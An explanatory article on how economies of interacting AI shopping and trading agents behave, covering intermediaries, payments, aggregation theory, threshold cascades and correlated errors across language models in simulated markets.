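# Emergent dynamics in economies of interacting AI agents, intermediaries and firms

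## AI agents, firms and intermediaries as parts of one economy

An AI agent is a software system built on a learned model that takes actions, such as buying, pricing or messaging, for someone else. In 2026 such agents search shops, answer customers, pay at the checkout and place trades, sometimes dealing with other agents. Economists have long modelled how prices, fashions, panics and cartels arise from the dealings of many people and firms, and researchers now apply those models to populations of AI agents. The work draws on the economics of markets and organisations, game theory and the study of networks. All of it has to deal with the fact that a market can behave in ways no participant intends, so a careful test of one agent may reveal little about how many of them together will affect prices or the stability of a financial system.

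### One purchase from end to end

Suppose a shopper in Ohio asks Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta offers in the United States, to find a winter coat for less than $150. This example uses systems that companies ran or announced in late 2026. The shopper is Muse's *principal*, the person or firm an agent acts for. Likewise, a retailer is the principal of the software that answers its customers' questions.

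Muse searches the shops and compares what it finds. This saves the shopper *transaction costs*, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them, apart from the price itself. An evening spent comparing twelve coats is a transaction cost. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents that act as personal shoppers to reduce these costs substantially. They also see a drawback. No shopper can spell out in advance everything she wants from a coat, so the agent will sometimes choose one she would not have chosen.

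The seller may also use an agent to talk to customers. The marketing-software company Klaviyo supplies shops with one called Customer Agent, and half of its conversations on Black Friday 2026 were about products, prices, discounts and recommendations. *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026), a Klaviyo release in Business News This Week, reports that about one in nine conversations was followed by an order within 24 hours. Klaviyo counted these orders itself, and some of those customers would have bought anyway. It describes the people asking as consumers, so a conversation between Muse and Customer Agent is the one speculative step in this purchase.

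An *intermediary* stands between the two and matches buyers with sellers, vouches for them, sets terms or holds stock. One example is an online marketplace that lists a thousand coat sellers and refunds buyers whose parcels never arrive. An intermediary can also refuse to let the agent in. According to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, Amazon cut Muse off from its site, citing its conditions of use, and United Airlines barred personal agents from booking flights, while Walmart plans to let Muse in under Walmart's own rules. Advertising gives retailers one reason to hesitate to let agents in, because agents are harder than human shoppers to sway with sponsored results and banners. Selling those ads earns a retailer far wider margins than selling goods, as Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) explains.

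Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Muse requests a stated sum, the shopper approves the total in the chat, and Link releases the means of payment. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method that the shopper has saved in Link. Elsewhere, according to Stripe, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the underlying card details. The wallet relies on a card network such as Visa, which has begun to build its own tools for identifying agents, authorising their payments and watching for fraud.

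The developer of the model an agent runs on is the last party, and the least visible to the shopper. Few shops train their own large language model. Hadfield and Koh describe how firms adjust a developer's base model with their own data. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can therefore run on the same base model, even if they have different names and opposed instructions. If the agent buys the wrong coat, the shopper may still bear the loss. Target's terms, for example, treat whatever an agent does on a shopper's behalf as authorised by the shopper.

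The sale also affects people outside it through *externalities*, which are costs or benefits of someone's action that fall on people who aren't part of the deal. For example, if Muse puts the last five coats in its basket while it compares them, other shoppers find none. An *equilibrium* is a state in which nobody would gain by changing what they do while everyone else stays the same. Two shops that both charge $120 for the coat are in equilibrium if either would lose profit by changing its price while the other kept its own, even if $120 is a bad price for buyers.

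An *emergent outcome* is a population-level result that arises from interactions between agents and can't be found by studying one agent alone. A common example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that many researchers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat it as a warning in *Virtual Agent Economies*, because those programs were far simpler than today's AI agents.

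### Unplanned or designed, open or sealed

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, sort agent economies by their origin and by what they call permeability. An agent economy can be designed for a purpose, or it can grow up unplanned as people and firms adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is the extent to which the agent economy and the outside world can influence each other, and it ranges from none in a sealed economy to high in an open one.

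| | Open to the human economy | Sealed off from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned | Personal agents such as Muse buying from shops across the web | No clear example |
| Designed | Walmart's accounts and gateway for shoppers' agents | Project Logos, a simulated financial market |

Origin is a property of the market as a whole, not of its members. Meta planned Muse in detail, but nobody planned the market made up of Muse, its rivals, and the shops that admit or exclude them. Walmart, by contrast, designed its own scheme. According to the Polish trade report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), Walmart announced on 21 October that each agent would get its own profile on the customer's account. The customer approves every purchase unless she sets a spending limit (Walmart's examples were $50, $100 and $200), and the store can still ask for approval below that limit. Agents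 may not change the payment method, and Walmart will block those that break its rules. The market is open because real goods and money pass through it. It is also only one retailer's part of a larger market that nobody designed, and a reader who drew the boundary more widely would move it up a row.

Project Logos is an example of a designed and sealed economy. Breeden (2026) mentions it in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England on 30 June, as part of the Bank's work with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The researchers place LLM agents, which make decisions by using a large language model to reason in text, in a simulated market and look for features of the agents' design that produce herding. Because the market is simulated, a crash in it doesn't cost savers any money.

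The empty cell is unsurprising. Agents spread unplanned because they are useful to people with money to spend, and that use links them to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues allow that some separation could arise by itself, for instance if trade between people and agents proved awkward, but they doubt that a fully sealed agent economy would be worth having outside of experiments. They are more interested in partial separation, such as a special currency for agents that people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. Agents could use it to settle small conflicts. In one scenario, two agents seek the same holiday accommodation for the same dates, one yields, and the other compensates it from its user's balance, which puts a price on what would otherwise be an externality.

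They expect none of this to happen by default. They argue that, without a change of course, the world is heading for a large agent economy that is unplanned and open, which in practice means agents taking part in the existing economy. No single actor can change that, because permeability depends on everyone's choices together. Amazon blocked Muse, for example, while Walmart was preparing to open up access.

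### How far agents transact in 2026

Estimates of AI agents' share of online shopping differ by a factor of about a hundred, mainly because they count different things. The software company Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in online spending worldwide in the week around Black Friday, or about 21%. That figure includes any sale in which a recommendation played a part. The consultancy Bain counted only purchases that agents made themselves, and put them at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

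AI tools now commonly recommend products to shoppers. Visa's holiday survey, published on 30 October, found that 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, up from 47% a year before. On Cyber Monday, when Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online, traffic from AI tools to US retail sites was 91% higher than the year before, according to Adobe's data in CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026). Adobe counts clicks on links, so these visitors were people who decided at the shop whether to buy. They were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026), but Adobe did not disclose what share of all visits came from AI tools. Bain estimates the share at less than 1%, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

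An AI tool's recommendation also does not determine where the shopper buys. In an August survey for PYMNTS's *From Prompt to Purchase*, about 60% of respondents had made their latest AI-assisted purchase on Amazon, and only 2.5% named a direct link from the AI tool as their main reason for buying where they did.

Purchases by AI agents are growing very fast from a very small base. Daily spending through Link's wallet for agents rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, according to Stripe's own figures, which don't include dollar amounts. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported on 18 October that about 200 agents used Link, up from about 70 in September, and that they remained a small part of its business. Agents' daily spending through Link reached a record on Black Friday, 95% above the Friday before, but total US online retail spending rose much more between the same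 two days, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe figures in COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. If Link is typical, agents' share of online spending was probably lower on Black Friday than a week earlier.

Other counts also show that agents buy from many retailers but make few of the purchases. Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, saw agents place orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but agents made well under 1% of all purchases. At Uber, about 500 of some 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October came through AI agents, fewer than two in a million. Estimates of the size of a typical agent order differ. Bain's two percentages imply that an agent's purchase is worth about half the average one, whereas Forter, another fraud-prevention company, reported an average of $221 for agents' orders and $98 for orders people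 placed themselves. Forter's data cover only its own network, and neither company's sample may be representative of the whole market.

The market for payments between pieces of software looks large when measured by transactions but tiny when measured in dollars. The data company Allium counted 68.3 million payments by agents on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each.

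For now, most AI agents need a person's approval to complete a purchase, so the person can stop a mistake before the order is placed. OpenAI opened its ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November to a limited group of American subscribers, who confirm every payment, for example with a fingerprint. Link currently works the same way, though Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announces plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking. But in a survey by the identity-software company Okta, summarised in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 67% of respondents said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase unreviewed, and 31% said they were likely to.

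The best official account of AI agents in financial trading is Breeden's June 2026 speech for the Bank of England, which reports that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, though she adds that this could change quickly. Computerised trading is much older and already dominates some markets, but most of it follows fixed rules and involves no agent in the sense used here. Small traders may be ahead of the banks. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, AI agents reportedly operate more than 30% of the wallets. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* (2026) gives this figure at third hand, and it does not measure the agents' share of the money. The commentary is by a hydrologist who had never traded before he built his own trading agent, and his case is perhaps better evidence than the percentage.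 People like him file no reports with a regulator, so official surveys of firms would miss them.

### From one agent to a million

Visa had 22 shopping agents make 15 purchases each of a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the purchases suited what the user needed. That rate is most of what a shopper with one agent needs to know, but the effect on the market also depends on which products made up the other 43%. If the unsuitable purchases are spread over hundreds of products, they roughly offset one another and no price changes much. If most are of the same laptop, its maker receives many orders that no shopper wanted, and the price may rise for everyone.

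Hadfield and Koh state that, for agents' mistakes to leave prices undistorted, the market must be large enough that no single buyer moves the price, and the mistakes must average out to zero and be independent of one another. Testing a single agent cannot establish independence, because independence is a property of the group. Such a test also shows little about how agents react to one another's prices, orders and messages, since those reactions begin only when there are other agents to react to. This raises the question of when knowing about one agent is enough to predict what a million will do together.

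## When the behaviour of many agents can and cannot be read off one

The simplest way to predict what a million shopping agents will do is to study one and multiply. If an agent buys something unsuitable in 43% of tests, a million agents that make one purchase each should make about 430,000 unsuitable purchases. This is a *single-agent aggregate model*, and economists call the typical agent it scales up the *representative agent*. A well-known estimate of what AI will add to the economy uses the same kind of multiplication.

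### Multiplying up the gains from AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He first circulated the paper in 2024. Its formula is:

Productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP. He then assumes firms will find AI profitable for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, a figure he borrows from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments he relies on, AI cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66%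 over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity in an efficient economy becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by that gain multiplied by the activity's sales as a share of GDP. For example, if parcel delivery has sales worth 2% of GDP and becomes 10% more productive, total productivity rises by about 0.2%. Some drivers will move to other work, but this adds almost nothing to the total, because in an efficient economy a driver already produces about as much value in delivery as she would elsewhere. The theorem therefore allows people to react to one another, but their reactions barely change the total if markets are efficient and the changes are small.

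Much of the later dispute is about the inputs. Later evidence is fairly consistent with the 27%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experiments in real workplaces find productivity gains of 15–30%, and controlled studies usually find 20–60%. But *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same method and gets about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure. It uses an average productivity boost of 175% per task, extrapolated from experiments with newer models.

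That estimate looks too high for the method. Replacing 27% with 175% and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs gives only about 4.3%, so the study must also have raised another input. A productivity boost is also different from a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for each task, and the formula gives about 1.6% for a 64% saving. Still, Acemoglu's figures for how many tasks AI can profitably affect may now be too low, because they predate agents that can work on long tasks alone.

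Other critics dispute what the estimate covers. The reply *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that Acemoglu describes four channels through which AI could raise productivity, but his number comes from only two: automating more tasks and giving workers tools that make them better at their tasks. It leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do and entirely new tasks. His first draft put the gain at 0.71% over ten years, or less than 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about that draft, considered a rise of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, compared with the draft's 0.07.

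There are also reasons to expect less. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative data in which chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours, even though experiments found large gains on single tasks. It adds that researchers rarely measure directly how the gains vary across tasks and firms. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by the economist Charles Jones on "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them because AI does not speed them up.

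Hardly any of this dispute concerns how AI systems affect one another. Omitting those effects may be reasonable when forecasting a ten-year average, but it is much riskier when forecasting the price of a share or a coat this afternoon.

### Why a group need not behave like its members

Suppose two purchasing agents each have $12 a day to spend on stationery. The notebook agent is told to buy six notebooks and spend the rest on pens. The pen agent is told to buy six pens and spend the rest on notebooks. Prices change between Monday and Tuesday.

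| | Monday: notebook $2, pen $1 | Tuesday: notebook $1, pen $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook agent | 6 notebooks, 0 pens | 6 notebooks, 3 pens |
| Pen agent | 3 notebooks, 6 pens | 0 notebooks, 6 pens |
| Together | 9 notebooks, 6 pens | 6 notebooks, 9 pens |

Together, the two agents buy more notebooks on the day notebooks are expensive and more pens on the day pens are expensive. No sensible single buyer with $24 would do this, because it would be choosing Monday's basket over Tuesday's on Monday and Tuesday's over Monday's on Tuesday, even though the rejected basket cost only $21 each day. Neither agent contradicts itself in this way. The notebook agent, for instance, would have needed $15 to buy its Tuesday basket on Monday.

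The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, established in the 1970s, shows how general the problem is. In Gérard Debreu's version, described in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman 1992), only three properties of a textbook buyer's *excess demand*, the amount of each good the buyer wants beyond what they already own, are certain to carry over to the group's: small price changes cause no sudden jumps, the goods wanted cost exactly as much as the goods offered for sale, and only relative prices matter. Any pattern of total excess demand with these properties can come from some group of textbook buyers, as long as no price is too close to zero. A market of perfectly consistent agents may therefore have several equilibria, or an equilibrium from which prices move away after a small disturbance.

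Making the agents more alike does not rule out the same strange patterns. Kirman and a co-author proved that they can arise even when all buyers have identical preferences and nearly equal incomes. So shopping agents that all run one model with one set of instructions could produce them if their budgets differ slightly. The theorem shows only that this is possible, not how often it happens.

A representative agent exists under strict conditions. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) describes one such condition, which William Gorman found in 1953. Total demand depends only on prices and total income if all buyers would spend an extra dollar in the same way. The stationery agents do not meet this condition, because on Monday the notebook agent would spend an extra dollar on pens and the pen agent would spend it on notebooks.

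Jackson and Yariv ask a slightly different question. Suppose people share one kind of utility function, which measures how much they value an outcome, but differ in a trait such as patience or attitude to risk. Can someone with the same kind of utility function and a trait somewhere in between stand for the whole group? They prove that this works for private goods only if utility has the form

V(x; a) = c·x + h(a)

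where x is what the person receives, a is the trait, c is the same for everyone, and h(a) depends on the trait alone. An extra dollar must therefore be worth the same to everybody, however much they already have. That rules out any dislike of risk, which most models of traders need.

Kirman also objects to using representative agents to judge policy. He cites a study of margin requirements, which limit how much traders may borrow to buy shares. Such a rule changes the behaviour of some traders and not others, so an agent that represented the whole market before the rule no longer does afterwards. A daily spending cap on AI agents would raise the same problem, because it would affect only the heavy spenders. A representative agent can even prefer one situation to another when every person it represents has the opposite preference.

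Kirman's last objection is that when data contradict a representative-agent model, they may not show whether its theory of behaviour is wrong or the group doesn't act like one agent. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, illustrate this with an artificial economy of many households. To reproduce its totals with a single household, they had to give that household a utility function that changed over time or one that broke a standard assumption of economics. The households in the artificial economy had neither feature, so the need for them came from aggregation.

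### One hundred trading agents

In the stationery example, neither agent pays attention to what the other does, but trading agents may react directly to how many others are selling. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard model of such reactions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. In his model, a person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person does.

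Suppose 100 trading agents hold the same share, and each sells once a certain number of others have sold. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 sells without waiting. The agent with threshold 1 sees that sale and sells too, which prompts the agent with threshold 2 to sell, and so on until all 100 have sold. If the agent with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the agent with threshold 0 would sell, because every other agent would be waiting for at least two sales.

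| Thresholds of the 100 agents | Average threshold | Agents that sell |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, but 1 becomes 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The same, but 50 becomes 51 | 49.51 | 50 |
| All 49.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
| All 1 | 1 | 0 |

A representative-agent model uses the fourth row, in which every agent has the average threshold, and predicts no sales. This is almost right for the second row and completely wrong for the first, though the average thresholds in those two rows differ by only a hundredth. The last row comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its agents are much more willing to sell than those in the first row, but none will sell first. Selling spreads to everyone only if, at each stage, the number of sales so far meets the threshold of at least one agent who has not yet sold.

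Granovetter also drew groups of 100 at random from one large population whose thresholds followed a bell curve. The groups had almost the same average threshold, but the process stopped at very different points. By analogy, two brokers could recruit clients from the same public, give each client the same agent with personal settings, and see sell-offs of very different sizes.

The model does make one assumption that exaggerates this unpredictability. Its agents follow their thresholds exactly, whereas an LLM agent may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the exact rule with a probability of acting:

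p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the agent's threshold, L is the percentage of the group that has already acted, and a smaller m means more randomness. The model also lets agents change their minds. With m at 0.2, agents depart from the exact rule about 3% of the time on average. In the second row of the table, where selling stalls after one sale, each of the two agents with threshold 2 now has a 45% chance of selling in the next round, so selling soon gets past the gap. In the simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. If trading agents resemble this model, making each one perfectly consistent could make the market harder to predict.

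### What a test of one agent leaves out

These examples suggest three reasons why the total may differ from a multiple of one agent's behaviour. Agents may make the same mistake at the same time (correlation), they may react to one another (feedback), and the outcome may depend on who can see or deal with whom (links). The usual tests, which examine one AI system at a time, can miss all three. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that errors acceptable in one agent could compound in a network of many.

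Suppose a developer tests a trading agent in 1,000 market situations and it wrongly sells in ten of them, an error rate of 1%. A firm then deploys 10,000 copies. If the copies err independently, about 100 will sell wrongly in any given situation, which may barely affect the market. If they all err together, none will sell wrongly in 99 situations out of 100, and all 10,000 will sell at once in the other. The average is 100 wrong sales per situation in both cases, so multiplying the error rate by the number of copies gives the right average but doesn't reveal the risk of a crash. The next section gives the formula for how much correlation widens the range of outcomes.

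Feedback can also make the estimated average wrong. The developer wrote the 1,000 test situations in advance, and the agent's actions did not change them. In the market, the first 100 wrong sales push the price down, and the other 9,900 agents then face a falling price that may not have appeared in any test. The 1% error rate is a poor guide to how they will behave.

The links between agents can change the outcome even when every agent stays the same, and no test of an agent alone would show this. In the first row of the table, the agent with threshold 1 sells because it sees the first sale. If it could see only the 50 agents with the highest thresholds, it would see no sales and would wait. The process would then stop after one sale, as it does in the second row.

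Hammond and colleagues include all three problems in a longer list of risk factors. They place correlated failures and the spread of errors under network effects, and feedback loops under destabilising dynamics. They acknowledge that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025, so part of their case rests on simulations and on older technologies such as automated trading. Hadfield and Koh found few tests of how AI agents perform in groups, and they warn that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow once many agents respond to one another.

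### When individual detail hardly matters

Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) argues that a market can respond predictably to prices even when individual shoppers choose at random. Suppose each shopper has $12 and spends all of it, splitting it at random between notebooks and pens. On average $6 goes on notebooks, which buys six at $1 each or three at $2. Demand falls when the price rises, even though no shopper has any preference, because the same money buys fewer notebooks. If a million shoppers choose independently, they will buy very close to six million notebooks at $1 or three million at $2. Anyone who knows the shoppers' budgets and the prices can predict total demand without studying how they think.

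Differences between buyers can help in a similar way. If every shopping agent switches to a cheaper brand as soon as a coat passes $120, demand for the coat collapses at that price. But if the agents' limits are spread evenly between $80 and $160, demand declines gradually. Despite his criticism, Kirman reports an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which sufficiently spread-out preferences give a market one stable equilibrium. The buyers don't need to choose well for this to happen, as long as they stay within their budgets.

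In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers in a continuous double auction, a market in which anyone may bid or ask at any time and a trade happens as soon as a bid and an ask meet. In one version, each buyer bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to that buyer, and each seller asked for a random amount between the good's cost and an upper limit. In a second version, the programs had no such limits and could trade at a loss.

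Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieves. If a coat costs a seller $80 and is worth $120 to a buyer, selling it creates a gain of $40 whatever the price. With the limits in place, efficiency came close to 100%. According to LiCalzi and colleagues (2011), human traders achieve similar efficiency, although the result remains controversial and random traders do far worse than people in some other settings. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes mostly from the structure of the auction and hardly at all from the traders' intelligence or motives.

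Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute that conclusion. Gode and Sunder described the limits as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it cannot stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows that value. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the limit is instead rational behaviour within each program, which never makes a trade that would leave it worse off. The unlimited programs faced the same auction rules and did not reach efficient outcomes, which supports this reading.

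Gjerstad and Shachat also show that the random traders' prices never settled. Prices typically had a standard deviation of 8.53 in the simulations, compared with 1.70 in later rounds with human traders. This fell to 1.74 when simulated traders used past bids and trades to estimate whether an offer would succeed. Efficiency can be high even when prices vary widely, because it depends on who trades and not on the price they pay. Sunder (2022) himself says in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that simple simulated traders show that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

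The details of how individual agents behave therefore matter least when agents refuse trades that would harm their principals, choose independently or differ widely, and pay little attention to what others have just done. For example, a random trader that ignores past prices cannot react to a fall by selling. These details also matter less for average demand, or for who ends up with the goods, than for how prices move over time.

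A developer can test only the first of these conditions on a single agent. Visa's test suggests that current shopping agents may not meet it, because an agent that misjudges what a laptop is worth to its principal cannot reliably refuse to overpay.

### Simulating every agent

An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation that gives each agent its own rule of behaviour, lets the agents interact and records the total. Both Granovetter's threshold groups and Gode and Sunder's auction fit this description. Researchers can make the agents differ, limit who sees whom, and study a market that has not yet reached equilibrium or never does. They can also run the simulation thousands of times to estimate how often a crash occurs. In 1992 Kirman recommended a similar approach, arguing that economists should study traders who deal directly with one another and learn in simple ways.

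The cost is a large number of free parameters, which are values the modeller must choose or estimate. A representative-agent model of the sell-off needs one threshold. A model of 100 separate agents needs 100 thresholds, and if each agent may or may not be able to see each of the others, it also needs 9,900 choices about links. With so much freedom, very different models can fit the same event. (If LLM agents play the traders, the modeller writes fewer rules by hand but must show that they behave like the agents they stand for, a problem for the later section on testing.)

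For example, suppose exactly 50 of the 100 agents sold. The thresholds could be those in the third row of the table, where 50 becomes 51, or they could be 0 for half the agents and 99 for the rest. One further sale would make everyone sell in the first case and nobody else in the second, so a regulator who assumed the wrong thresholds could badly misjudge the danger. Records of when each agent sold would distinguish the two cases, because the 50 sales happen one after another in the first and all at once in the second.

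## Shared models and errors that do not cancel out

In the last section's example, 10,000 copies of a trading agent erred either independently or all together. Real groups of agents fall between these extremes. *Model monoculture*, in which many agents depend on the same few underlying models, pushes them towards erring together. Even a small correlation between agents' errors makes a large difference.

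### Why part of the error survives averaging

Suppose each of N agents makes an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², the average of its square. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of agents, divided by N²:

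Variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As agents join, the first term shrinks towards zero, while the second stays the same because it does not contain N. Each agent's error has a part of its own and a part that all the agents share. In a large group the individual parts offset one another, but the shared part remains. If a million agents overvalue a laptop by $30 for the same reason, their average is also $30 too high.

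In the trading example, each copy errs 1% of the time, so σ² is 0.0099 (1% times 99%). The average number of wrong sales is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if errors are independent and about 315 if their correlation is only 0.1. Because the number of wrong sales cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation of 315 means that many situations produce few wrong sales and an occasional one produces a large sell-off. Deploying a million copies would cut the standard deviation from 0.1% of all copies to 0.01% if errors were independent, but would leave it at about 3.1% with a correlation of 0.1.

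The *effective number* of independent agents in a group is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the group's. For N agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). In a large group this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million agents varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones.

### How often different models make the same mistake

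Using models from several companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made the same mistakes more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common.

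Unrelated models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. The remaining excess agreement averages about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. This correction helps identify which models are alike, but it removes the mistakes that nearly all language models make, which are the most dangerous in a market full of language models.

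Tieman and Markou also offer a way to choose models that fail differently. They compress two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, since texts with shared patterns compress better together. The least similar pairs by this measure had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Comparing the meaning of the answers did not separate the pairs this way.

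A model's confidence may not help identify a mistake it shares with other models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

Copies of one model are much more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty agents were equivalent to only about 1.5. The market price indicated the right answer about 68% of the time, and a single agent chose it about 70% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

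Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference tuning, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. It raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 in one 70-billion-parameter model. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so skipping it to reduce the correlation would make the model less accurate. The test questions were built around popular misconceptions, which may inflate the correlations, and a crowd of people would probably also get many of the same questions wrong.

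### Seven models in a simulated stock market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply the variance formula to trading. They split each agent's order into two parts:

Order = λ × (true value − price) + residual

The first part is *corrective*, because it pushes the price towards the true value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains, and λ measures how strongly the agent responds to the gap. The residual, or *non-corrective* part, is the rest of the agent's trading, which is not necessarily a mistake. It may be a reaction to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash, for example.

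The researchers gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the price gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the corrective part and correlated the residuals of each pair of models. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, whether capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models' residuals.

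The evidence that correlation rises with capability is weaker than it looks. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model can shift six data points. The regression treats the pairs as independent, which makes its p-values too low (0.001 for the Arena rating). Tieman and Markou avoid this problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs, though seven models would be a small sample for this method. The two measures of capability also rank some models differently. Among the eight models in the paper's appendix (one more than in the main text), GPT-5.4 nano is second lowest on MMLU-Pro but third highest on Chatbot Arena.

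The residuals may also reflect sensible behavior that the models share. Ross and colleagues remove only the response to the price gap, so if two models both sensibly trade less when volatility is high, that shared response counts as non-corrective correlation. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model.

Even if correlation rises with capability, the floor, ρσ², need not rise, because better models may have a smaller σ². For example, a correlation of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04 give a floor of 0.012, while a correlation of 0.6 and a variance of 0.01 give 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both terms, but their regression covers only the correlation.

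Their market simulations show more directly when agreement helps and when it hurts. The true value of a single share starts at $100, rises to $120 in round 33 and falls to $90 in round 66, where it stays until the simulation ends at round 100. LLM agents trade alongside *noise traders*, programs that buy and sell at random, and the price moves with net orders. As LLM agents replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely with all three models tested. When only LLM agents remained, the average gap between price and true value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it responded most cautiously to mispricing.

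This supports one reply to worries about monoculture. When agents agree on a correct signal, the effects of their agreement don't cancel out either, and they move the price to where it should be.

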